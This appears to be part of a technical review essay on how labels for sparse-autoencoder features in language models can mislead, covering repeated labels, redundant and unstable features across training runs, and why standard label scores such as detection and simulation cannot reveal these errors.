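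where nₐ is the number of features with label a, and the sum runs over all the labels. McCann calls this quantity descriptive resolution. In information theory it is the mutual information between features and labels, and the sum on the right is the remaining entropy, or uncertainty.

Suppose there are eight features. Four have the label "plural nouns", two have "singular nouns", one has "dates" and one has "Hebrew text". Identifying one feature among eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Half of the features are labelled "plural nouns", which leaves log₂ 4 = 2 bits unresolved. A quarter are labelled "singular nouns", which leaves 1 bit. The other two labels each apply to only one feature, so they leave 0 bits. The average uncertainty is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25 bits, so the labels resolve 1.75 of the 3 bits, or 58 per cent.

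Identifying one of 722 equally likely features takes 9.50 bits of information. The labels provide 6.65 bits, or 70 per cent, and the remaining 2.85 bits equal the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2). A set of labels can provide at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, so 235 labels could provide at most 7.9 bits, however evenly people used them. Identifying one feature in a dictionary of 16,384, a common size, would take 14 bits.

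The measure has two limitations. It counts a shared label as the same loss whether the two features are nearly identical or have little in common. It also compares labels letter by letter, so "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" count as different labels although they seem to mean the same thing.

### How far the figures generalise

The 82.1 per cent can't be generalised to all features, because Marks and colleagues did not choose features at random. Much of their work was on subject-verb agreement. They gave the models sentence openings that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and looked for the features with the largest effect on the choice between verbs like "is" and "are". This search should find many features for plural nouns. Of the 15 most common labels, 13 are about singular and plural forms and cover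 307 of the 722 features. The other two, "she" and "he", probably come from a second task, in which the models had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies and the researchers looked for features that responded to gender rather than profession.

A random sample of the same size would probably contain far fewer repeated labels, but it would also miss many of the repeats in the full dictionary. If a feature in a dictionary of 16,384 shares its label with exactly one other, a random sample of 722 that includes the first has only about a 4 per cent chance of including the second.

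Pooling layers and models also makes the results harder to interpret. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 occur in at least two layers. McCann argues that features in different layers cannot be the same feature in any standard sense, because each autoencoder belongs to one layer. This seems too strong, since a model may well carry the information that a noun is plural through many layers. The same label would then be correct in each layer, and two such features could count as the same by their activations. McCann accepts that some of this repetition may be harmless, but leaves separating it from the harmful kind to later work.

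Still, pooling cannot explain all of the repetition. The labels resolve 61.8 per cent of the possible bits within Gemma alone and 80.9 per cent within Pythia alone. The 101 features labelled "plural nouns" occur at 18 sites, so they come from at most 36 dictionaries, even if both models have one at every site. At most 35 of these features could be the only one with that label in their dictionary, so at least 66 must share a dictionary with another "plural nouns" feature.

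A smaller problem is that the study's counts don't add up. It gives 470 features for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, with one duplicate, which makes 746, not 722. The missing 24 hardly affect the conclusion, because even if each had a unique label, 79.5 per cent of the features would still share a label.

More importantly, McCann did not compare the activations, directions or effects of the features that share a label, so the study counts shared labels, not jingle fallacies. Some of the 101 features may be near-duplicates, and others may have little in common beyond grammar. When a paper reports that a model uses a "plural nouns" feature for some task, McCann advises readers to take this to mean one of the features with that label.

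### Repetition in machine-written labels

People wrote all of the labels in that collection. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat more, because explainers see fewer activations than the human annotators did and because, McCann argues, the usual scores do not penalise repetition. It is just as plausible that machine-written labels repeat less often word for word, since they are often much longer than three words, and two 139-character sentences will rarely match exactly even if they mean the same thing. Counting shared machine-written labels therefore requires comparing their meanings.

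He and colleagues did this a month later with 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which make almost 2 million pairs. For each pair, they calculated the decoder similarity and how similar the two labels were in meaning. To compare the labels they used an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They then took the 10 per cent of pairs with the lowest decoder similarity and calculated what share were also among the 10 per cent with the most similar labels. The share was 15.92 per cent for Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, 6.66 per cent for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3.74 per cent for labels by an explainer that He and colleagues trained.

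If each set of labels has its own cut-off for the top 10 per cent, as the definition suggests, then shuffling the labels at random among the features would give about 10 per cent. By that standard, the default labels did worse than chance on these pairs, and Claude's did better. But similar labels may be accurate for some of the pairs, because the lowest decoder similarities are probably negative, and two features with opposing directions can be about the same subject. The measure also favours the trained explainer, which receives the decoder direction as input, whereas the Neuronpedia labels come from passages.

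None of these percentages is the share of features whose labels are identical. In one of the pairs that He and colleagues show, the default labels are "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". These are different labels, but they are similar enough to mislead someone skimming a list. GPT-4o-mini and Claude labeled the same features, so the large gap between their results suggests that much of the repetition comes from the explainer rather than the features.

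*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) includes a test of whether a language model can match a feature to its label. (An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another and the output.) The model received the passages for a feature along with ten machine-written labels, nine of which belonged to other features. It picked the right label 79.9 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing.

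That is a good result for ten candidates, but a dictionary contains thousands. If each wrong label has the same independent chance of ranking above the right one, a success rate of 79.9 per cent against nine rivals implies a chance of about 2.5 per cent each. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, about 400 wrong labels would then rank above the right one. This estimate is rough, and some of the mistakes will come from the model that did the matching rather than from the labels. Neither this test nor the pair comparison measures the proportion of features in a whole dictionary that have the same label, in meaning, as another feature.

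### Shared labels and polysemantic features

A label shared by several features is different from a polysemantic feature, which is a single feature that responds to several unrelated things. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles. An accurate label for it would have to name both. The "plural nouns" features don't have this problem. Each may respond to a single kind of thing, and the label may be true of every one.

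Zhang and Wang also distinguish polysemantic features from redundant ones, which are different features that represent the same concept. They detect redundant features by their nearly identical decoder directions. It is often correct to give redundant features the same label, but you can't tell from a shared label alone whether the features are redundant or the label is too broad to distinguish them.

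Polysemantic features can, however, lead to shared labels. Suppose the five strongest passages for the Socrates and Los Angeles feature all mention Los Angeles. The explainer will label the feature "Los Angeles", and the dictionary may already have another feature with that label that responds only to the city. An analyst who treats the two features as the same commits the jingle fallacy, and may then report that a philosophy lecture activated the model's representation of Los Angeles. *SAGE* (2025) similarly criticizes single-pass labeling methods for often failing to account for features with several distinct patterns.

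How much a mislabelled feature matters also depends on how much it contributes. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input, and more than 30 per cent in some dictionaries. They also found that the features with the largest share of activation were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. McCann's percentage counts every feature once, so it gives these features no more weight than ones that are rarely active.

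### Features named after a behaviour they accompany

Researchers studying a particular behaviour often begin with the label and look for features to fit it. To find "reasoning" features, for example, they compare activations on texts with and without step-by-step reasoning, and select the features whose activations differ most. This method also selects features that respond to cues that merely tend to accompany reasoning, such as the word "wait". If the researchers call all of these "reasoning features", one label covers features that respond to quite different cues. The label also names the behaviour itself, and concluding from it that such a feature represents the model's reasoning is another form of the jingle fallacy. Labels for other behaviours with typical wording, including deception, carry the same risk.

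Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that the sparsity penalty encourages this error. In their simplified model, the activity vector on a reasoning text is

h = a v + b g

Here v is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and it is the same in every text. The vector g stands for everything else about the reasoning, such as its phrasing and how it divides the problem into steps. It varies at random from text to text over n other directions, and its average squared length is 1. The numbers a and b set the sizes of the two parts. Ma and colleagues assume a perfect dictionary, with one feature for the cue and one for each of the n other directions, all perpendicular. They then work out which features will be active.

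If h has size s along a feature's direction, the best activation z minimises (s − z)² + λz, the squared error plus the penalty. The solution is z = s − λ/2 if s is greater than λ/2, and zero otherwise. With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the threshold is 0.2. The cue has size 1, so its feature is active at 0.8. If the rest of the reasoning spreads evenly over 100 directions, its size along each is 0.1, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. This is below the threshold, so none of those 100 features is active. The reconstruction therefore includes only the cue, even though the rest of the reasoning was equally large in the activity vector.

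When the spread is random, a few directions will exceed the threshold by luck. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length that survives from the second part is at most

b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

In the example, u is 2 and the limit is 5.4 per cent of the original. With 400 directions instead of 100, u is 4 and the limit is below 0.01 per cent.

The weak point is the assumption that g varies at random around zero. This excludes any direction, other than the cue, that all reasoning texts share. If a language model did have a single direction for reasoning, that direction would survive the penalty just as the cue does. Ma and colleagues describe the argument as a motivation for their experiments, which provide stronger evidence.

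They required a genuine reasoning feature to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive on other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and to remain active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its content. They examined 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning texts, using general web text for comparison. The reasoning texts included worked solutions to hard mathematics problems. They concentrated on middle and late layers, partly because features in middle layers depend least on particular tokens, which should have improved the chances of finding genuine reasoning features.

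In each combination, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text, as measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For the three main models, the average d of the selected features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, so they were good candidates by the usual method.

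The first test inserted a few of a feature's most activating tokens, often just three, into web text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, this raised activation by at least a small effect in 45 to 90 per cent of features. These figures are generous because Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the tokens and kept the strongest result for each feature. Across the 14 combinations for the main models, an average of 44 per cent of features showed a large effect, and only 26 per cent showed a negligible one.

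For the second test, Ma and colleagues took up to 20 features that had passed the first test from each of the 14 combinations, 248 in total, and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples. Gemini guessed what pattern each feature detected and wrote texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning. It also reworded passages of reasoning to remove the pattern but keep the argument. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation on it was more than half of the feature's maximum on the original passages. A reworded passage counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.

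None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to the formal style of phrases like "The problem asks".

This is strong evidence that the usual comparison of texts cannot justify the label "reasoning", but weaker evidence that the label fits no feature. A determined search might also find counterexamples for features with uncontroversial labels, and Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgment. The texts were only 64 tokens (about 50 words) long, which is short for a chain of reasoning. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning may be spread over many features, or that a single feature may combine a cue with part of the reasoning.

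Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment on three of the features in Gemma 3 12B. Raising a feature did not improve the model's accuracy on either of two tests. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy was 26.7 per cent without steering and 20.0, 10.0 and 26.7 per cent with the three features. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was 37.9 per cent without steering and 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent with it. The fall from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent is large, although the paper's abstract calls the changes minimal. It may only mean that steering this strongly disrupts the model. Ma and colleagues do not treat steering as a reliable test, because simply adding certain words can raise scores on these benchmarks.

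## How do different labels come to name the same thing, and how often?

Few people who read labels as similar as "percent signs" and "the % symbol after a number" would conclude that they name two different things, so the labels that lead to the jangle fallacy usually differ in meaning as well as wording. Explainers can produce such labels when they label one feature twice, near-duplicates in the same dictionary, or counterparts in separately trained dictionaries.

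### One feature, two labels

The best-known demonstration predates the use of sparse autoencoders on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. For each neuron, they found the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four text collections, and looked for something each set of ten had in common. The collections were questions from Quora, two sets of sentences from Wikipedia, and online novels.

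On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. An annotator who saw only one collection might have labelled the neuron "questions about songs", "dated events" or "taking out an object", and the label would have fitted the sentences in that collection. Across the four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, after merging patterns that meant the same thing.

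They attribute this partly to the collections, each of which occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region in each collection. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top ten sentences for a direction often resemble one another whatever the direction represents. Even random directions produced patterns in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent for neurons and 14 per cent for randomly drawn sentences.

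Some neurons did have a meaning that held across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In a single collection, this would happen by chance 2/5! = 1.7 per cent of the time. It happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs within one collection and for 1.9 per cent in all four. Although 1.9 per cent is small, chance alone would almost never produce the same trend in four collections.

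Each of the three labels for neuron 221 describes what activates it in one collection, so the labels are not paraphrases. Concluding from them that there are three neurons would still be a jangle fallacy under any identity criterion, but it is easy to catch because the neuron has the same number in every collection.

A feature should be less likely than a neuron to get different labels, since it usually responds to fewer unrelated things. When van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed the corpus, the sample of passages or the explainer, the labels stayed similar in meaning by automatic measures, even when their scores changed a great deal. This is only mildly reassuring, because we don't know how similar the labels of unrelated features would be by the same measures.

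Changing the prompt also changes the label. Zhang and Wang had 2,240 features labelled three times, with limits of 15, 30 and 60 words. The average label grew from 23 words to 35 (the explainer evidently did not keep to the shortest limit). A judge then used the labels to rank three passages by how strongly they activated the feature. It got the whole order right 57.3 per cent of the time with the shortest labels and 60.2 per cent with the longest. On average, the extra words helped the judge only a little, so many of the differences between labels were probably harmless.

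Some differences between labels matter. Someone who saw the Gemma feature for Dart code labelled "web development" in one place and "Dart" in another could easily take it for two features. A database may also store several labels for one feature. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied models trained to have particular quirks, and used a language model to judge from the labels which features were relevant to each quirk. If a feature had several labels, the study used the first, so the order in which a database lists labels could affect the result.

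### Do human labellers agree?

Two annotators examined each set of ten sentences in the BERT study, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Their raw agreement looks high for neurons and random directions, but it has to be compared with chance. If a share p of all verdicts is "there is a pattern", two people who give that verdict at random at the same rate will agree with probability

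chance agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For random directions, both annotators found a pattern in 27 sets and disagreed about the other 6. So 60 of their 66 verdicts, or 91 per cent, were positive. At that rate, they would agree on 83 per cent of sets by chance. They actually agreed on 82 per cent.

| Source of the sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Agreement | Chance agreement |
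|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 20 | 3 | 2 | 92% | 73% |
| Random directions | 27 | 0 | 6 | 82% | 83% |
| Random sentences | 4 | 14 | 11 | 62% | 56% |

Neurons were the only case in which the annotators agreed much more than chance would predict, and the samples are small. The annotators also differed widely in how readily they found patterns. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that some patterns come more from the annotator's imagination than from the sentences.

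These figures concern whether a pattern exists. They don't show how often two people who both saw a pattern would describe it the same way, which matters most for the jangle fallacy. EleutherAI's comparison of human and machine labels for features doesn't show this either, because only one person wrote the human labels.

### Near-duplicates in one dictionary

Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if the cosine between their decoder directions is at least 0.7. This is a fairly lenient threshold, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees, but unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never come that close. Zhang and Wang looked for redundant pairs in more than 600 dictionaries. They divided each dictionary's features into quarters by dominance, which is a feature's share of the total activation on a token, averaged over many tokens:

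dominance on one token = fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

If three features are active on a token with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance there is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Features were ranked by dominance and split into quarters. For every type of autoencoder, fewer than 4 per cent of the features in each quarter had a redundant partner, on average. Some dictionaries had much higher rates, including one for a tiny model trained on children's stories, where 28.6 per cent of the features in the most dominant quarter had a redundant partner.

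In the median dictionary, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. In standard autoencoders, 26 per cent of the ten most dominant features had a redundant partner in the top quarter. But 28.5 per cent of the dictionaries showed no excess in the top quarter.

Duplicates probably survive partly because training discourages only some of them. Suppose an autoencoder may use at most 64 features on each token. Merging two features with the same direction frees a place for another feature if the two are always active together, but not if they are active on different tokens. Redundant pairs in the top quarter do have less similar encoder weights, with an average cosine of 0.43 against 0.66 in the other quarters. Zhang and Wang also point out that spreading one direction over several features reduces the number of dead features,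 which some training objectives penalise. A direction that matters on many tokens gives duplicates more tokens to divide among themselves, which may be why dominant features are duplicated most, but this is a conjecture.

Whether different labels for a redundant pair are misleading depends on where the two features are active. Zhang and Wang sorted redundant pairs by how much their active tokens overlapped. They counted a pair as duplicates if each feature was active on at least 80 per cent of the other's tokens. The right-hand column below applies their categories to labels:

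| Where the two features are active | Share of redundant pairs | What different labels would probably mean |
|---|---|---|
| On nearly the same tokens | 29.9% | A paraphrase, or labels that hide an identity |
| One mostly within the other's tokens | 15.3% | A real difference in scope |
| On almost entirely separate tokens | 21.5% | A real difference in when they are active, but much less in what they add |
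| On partly overlapping tokens | 33.3% | Depends on the pair |

A dictionary for the small model Pythia 160M has one feature that is active on "they" and another that is active on "he" and "she". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76, but in a fresh sample of text they were never active on the same token. Labels naming the different pronouns would reflect a real difference in which words activate each feature, though an analyst would be wrong to infer that the features also add very different vectors to the model's activity.

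Such clear cases may be uncommon. Zhang and Wang had GPT-5.6 Sol read passages for redundant pairs with almost no tokens in common and for control pairs with dissimilar directions, without telling it which were which. It identified two subclasses of one category, such as singular and plural pronouns, in 13.3 per cent of the redundant pairs and 3.3 per cent of the controls. It had too little evidence from the passages to judge more than half of the pairs in each group.

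Zhang and Wang also tested the effects of one pair. Another Pythia dictionary has a feature for "the" and a feature for possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with 7 in common. Their directions have a cosine of 0.74. Zhang and Wang added each direction, at equal strength, to the end of 18 short prompts such as "The committee's primary", where neither feature was active. Both raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. These increases were about 0.47 larger than those from the directions of two unrelated features.

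The labels "definite articles" and "possessives" would therefore correctly describe where these features are active, but an analyst who expected steering with the features to have opposite or unrelated effects would commit the jangle fallacy. The result covers only one pair of features and one output word, which Zhang and Wang chose after some exploration.

### Counterparts in separate dictionaries

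Features in different dictionaries have no common numbering, so comparing dictionaries requires a way to match their features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched features by their weights rather than taking the shortcut of matching their labels. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same texts in the same order. Only the random seed, and therefore the initial weights, differed.

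Paulo and Belrose then used an algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with a unique feature in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

Only 42 per cent of the features were shared, and only 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap increased with training time and decreased with dictionary size. It was also higher for autoencoders with the usual sparsity penalty than for the TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. Earlier studies of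 GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the usual penalty, had found overlaps above 90 per cent.

Paulo and Belrose also had every feature in two of the dictionaries labelled, and gave each label a detection score, which measures how well a judge can use it to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. The average score was 0.72. Some of the pairs they show are:

| Cosine | Label in one dictionary (score) | Label in the other (score) |
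|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Adverbs that express frequency (0.94) | Adverbs indicating frequency (0.99) |
| 0.75 | Percent symbols marking proportions or rates (0.95) | A percentage symbol denoting a proportion (0.97) |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |

The labels here are shortened. A human reader would see that the labels in each of the top two pairs paraphrase each other. A program that compared the lists word for word would count four different things, and an analyst who relied on that count would commit the jangle fallacy twice. The labels in the bottom pair correctly differ because the features are different. The algorithm paired them because it had to give every feature a partner, even when the other dictionary contained nothing similar.

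These pairs are illustrations and were not randomly sampled. For pairs above the 0.7 threshold, Paulo and Belrose chose ones in which both labels scored well, which makes disagreement less likely. They report that shared features tend to have similar labels, but give no figure for how often. Features that recurred in more dictionaries had higher-scoring labels on average, though many features that appeared in only one dictionary also had high-scoring labels. A high-scoring label is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same feature.

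### Unstable features and their labels

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature whose decoder direction was similar, with a cosine of at least 0.7:

reappearance rate = number of dictionaries with a match / 95

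The average rate was about 0.75, so on average about three-quarters of the features had a match in each other dictionary. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder weights did not have to match. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if at most 0.05. About 52 per cent were stable and 10 per cent unstable. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent.

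The labels of the two groups differ noticeably. Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B label the features, and then counted certain words in the labels with detection scores above 0.7:

| Word in the label | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 32.0% |

Unstable features tend to have labels about spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Stable features more often have labels about phrases, grammar or meaning, such as words related to peace and calmness. Given 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 new features as stable or unstable from their labels alone.

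The test used equal numbers from each group, which makes labels look more informative about stability than they are in a real dictionary. The word counts cover 1,020 unstable and 6,547 stable features, of which about 397 unstable and 740 stable features have "substring" in their labels. Even among these features, about 65 per cent are stable.

An unstable feature may still lie in a subspace that recurs across runs. Suppose one run learns three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between a feature from one set and a feature from the other is 2/3, or about 0.67, so none of the six has a match under the 0.7 criterion.

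Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The main directions of one run's unstable features also accounted for much of the variation among other runs' unstable features. They also built artificial data from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders reliably recovered the other 80, but features for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The experiment shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all of them in real models.

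The individual features differ in such a case, so different labels for them are correct. But the labels can mislead an analyst who compares the two lists and concludes that the runs captured different parts of the model's activity. That would be a jangle fallacy about the whole group of features, and matching features one at a time would not reveal it. Gerasimov and colleagues labelled the features of only one dictionary, so the word counts do not measure how much the labels for one such space vary between runs.

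Labels can also be plausible when few features are reproducible. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights produced few stable features, but some labels still had high detection scores. Similarly, annotators found patterns along random directions in BERT.

### How common are jangle errors?

Nobody appears to have measured directly how often matching features have labels that seem to name different things. The closest available evidence comes from Zhang and Wang, who compared 95,206 pairs of features from 136 dictionaries. They calculated each pair's decoder similarity and used an embedding model to measure how similar the two labels were in meaning. The rank correlation was 0.42, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs in the same order. It was positive in 130 of the 136 dictionaries.

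Features with similar directions therefore tend to have similar labels, with many exceptions. The correlation does not measure how many of these exceptions are similar features with different labels, how many are different features with similar labels, and how many come from errors by the explainer or the embedding model.

Researchers could measure jangle directly by showing readers only the labels of feature pairs that satisfy an identity criterion and asking whether the two features are the same. The share of pairs that readers wrongly judged to be different would be the jangle rate for that criterion. The rate could differ greatly between criteria, since about a fifth of the redundant pairs in Zhang and Wang's sample were almost never active together.

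Judging by the existing figures, someone who compares two dictionaries by their labels has far more opportunities to commit the jangle fallacy than someone who works within one. In a single dictionary, typically only a few per cent of features have a near-duplicate, and each feature has its own number. Between two training runs, 30 to 75 per cent of features had a counterpart in these studies, but no shared numbering links the pairs.

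## Do the standard scores for labels reveal either error?

The standard scores researchers use to check labels each compare one label with one feature, whereas the jingle and jangle fallacies are mistakes about whether two features are the same. An analyst can therefore commit either fallacy while relying on two labels that both score well.

### What the four common scores measure

Simulation is the oldest of the four scores and was part of Bills and colleagues' original labelling method. The judge reads a label and a text, and predicts how active the feature is on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the actual activations a:

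simulation = Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)(aₜ − ā) / √(Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)² · Σₜ (aₜ − ā)²)

Here t runs over the tokens, and p̄ and ā are averages. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no relation.

EleutherAI criticised simulation for scoring broad labels too highly. Its example is a feature active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that 100 tokens include "stop" four times, that the feature is equally active on three of these, and that its label is "the word 'stop'". A judge that predicts activity on all four still gets a correlation of 0.86. Simulation also cost almost 40 times as much as detection or fuzzing, the two scores EleutherAI was testing as replacements.

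For detection, the judge reads the label and some whole texts, and answers yes or no to whether each text activates the feature. EleutherAI used 50 activating texts, five from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 20 random texts that did not activate it. The score is the balanced accuracy:

detection = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of other texts rejected)

If the judge accepts 45 of the 50 activating texts and wrongly accepts 4 of the other 20, the score is ½ × (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. Some papers instead report the AUC, the probability that the judge rates a random activating text above a random other text, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no answers, the two scores are equal.

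Suppose now that the judge makes no mistakes, that half of the activating texts for the "stop" feature contain "don't stop" and half "won't stop", and that none of the 20 random texts contains "stop". Three possible labels would score as follows:

| Label | Activating texts accepted | Other texts rejected | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" (correct) | 50 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |
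| "stop" (too broad) | 50 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 25 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 0.75 |

If one text in a hundred contains "stop", 20 random texts have an 82 per cent chance of containing none, so detection will usually fail to distinguish the first two labels. Detection penalises the narrow label but not the broad one, and several features are more likely to share a broad label than a narrow one.

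Fuzzing tests whether a label identifies the right tokens within a text. EleutherAI took 70 activating texts for each feature. In 50 of them it marked the tokens on which the feature was active, and in the other 20 it marked randomly chosen inactive tokens. The judge had to classify each text's markings as correct or incorrect, and the score is again a balanced accuracy or AUC. EleutherAI found that its judge, Llama 3 70B, almost completely failed to identify the incorrect markings.

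Purity measures whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly express its label. The judge rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the label. Researchers discard the texts rated 1, rank the rest by the feature's activation, and compute the average precision. For each text rated 2, they calculate the share of texts up to and including it that are rated 2, then average these shares. If the ratings in order are 2, 2, 0, 2 and 0, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the purity is 0.92. A polysemantic feature with a label for only one of its meanings should score poorly, because texts about its other meanings will rank high too.

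### Why a score for one feature cannot reveal a relation

All four scores depend only on a label, a set of texts and the activations of a single feature. Suppose a feature labelled "base64 strings" has a detection score of 0.95. If researchers add a different feature with the same label to the dictionary, the original feature still scores 0.95. Its score also stays the same if they add an exact duplicate and label it "encoded images". The first addition makes a jingle fallacy possible, and the second makes a jangle fallacy possible.

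Comparing the scores of two features with the same label does little to reveal the jingle fallacy. Suppose that 5 per cent of all texts mention birds, and that 50 features, all labelled "birds", divide these texts among themselves, so that each is active on its own 0.1 per cent of all texts. For each feature, a perfect judge accepts every activating text and rejects about 95 per cent of the others, which gives a detection score of about 0.975. But no two of the features are ever active on the same text, so an analyst who treats them as one feature commits the jingle fallacy by the activation criterion.

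Detection is a better check on labels that name common properties. If a feature is active only on plural nouns in algebra, the label "plural nouns" should score badly. Most passages contain a plural noun, so the judge will wrongly accept most of the random texts. The low score shows that something is wrong with the label, but not whether other features have the same label.

An experiment by van der Ben and colleagues shows the opposite problem. They had one feature of Apertus-8B, an open Swiss language model, labelled four times, each time using passages from a different collection of texts. The labels described headings and titles, physical properties of objects, the attribution of statements to people, and assembly-language code. Few readers would guess that these labels belong to one feature. Yet their simulation scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.82, and their detection scores were all 0.60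 or 0.65. An analyst who counted four features could not have discovered the mistake from these scores.

### McCann's proposition

McCann gives a formal version of this limitation. Let f and g be two features with the same label that are active on exactly the same texts in a test set T. Let S be any score that depends only on the label and on which texts in T activate the feature. Then

S(f) = S(g)

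The proof takes one line because every input to the score is the same for both features. McCann concludes that detection cannot show whether a label distinguishes its feature from the others in the dictionary.

The conclusion is right, but the premise is so strict that there may be no error to detect. If two features are active on exactly the same texts, an analyst who infers from their shared label that they are the same feature may be correct.

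The premise covers only whether the features are active, so they could still differ in how strongly they activate or in their decoder directions. Suppose that f has activations of 10 and 1 on two one-token texts, while g has 1 and 10. Both are active on both texts, but their activation similarity is only 20/101, or about 0.2. Their decoder directions could also be perpendicular, even if the features are always active together. In either case, treating the features as one could be a jingle fallacy that detection would miss.

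For practical purposes, McCann relies on an approximate version. McCann argues that features with the same label should have correlated activations, because otherwise an expert would not have given them the same label, and that their detection scores should therefore be close. McCann did not measure either correlation. The first step is doubtful, since the 50 bird features share an accurate label and never overlap. But their scores are still equal, so the conclusion does not need this step. A high detection score is evidence that the label fits the feature, but not that it fits only that feature.

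McCann extends the argument to fuzzing and simulation. The premise would have to be even stricter for simulation, because that score also depends on how strongly the features are active. McCann also predicts that explainers optimised to score well will gradually produce more generic labels. The "stop" example makes this plausible, since the broad label scores no worse there, but the study does not test it.

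### Are the scores at least reliable?

Even if a score cannot compare two features, it could help to weed out bad labels. For that it must be reliable: the same feature should get about the same score when researchers change some arbitrary part of the procedure. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this in July 2026. They used dictionaries for two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 250 features per experiment in most cases. Gemini Flash was always the judge. They changed one thing at a time:

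- the collection of texts: the Pile (a mixed collection on which the dictionaries were trained), web pages, Wikipedia or computer code
- the draw: five random selections of ten passages from each feature's 100 most activating, with a new label each time
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original label or one of three paraphrases

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

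reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

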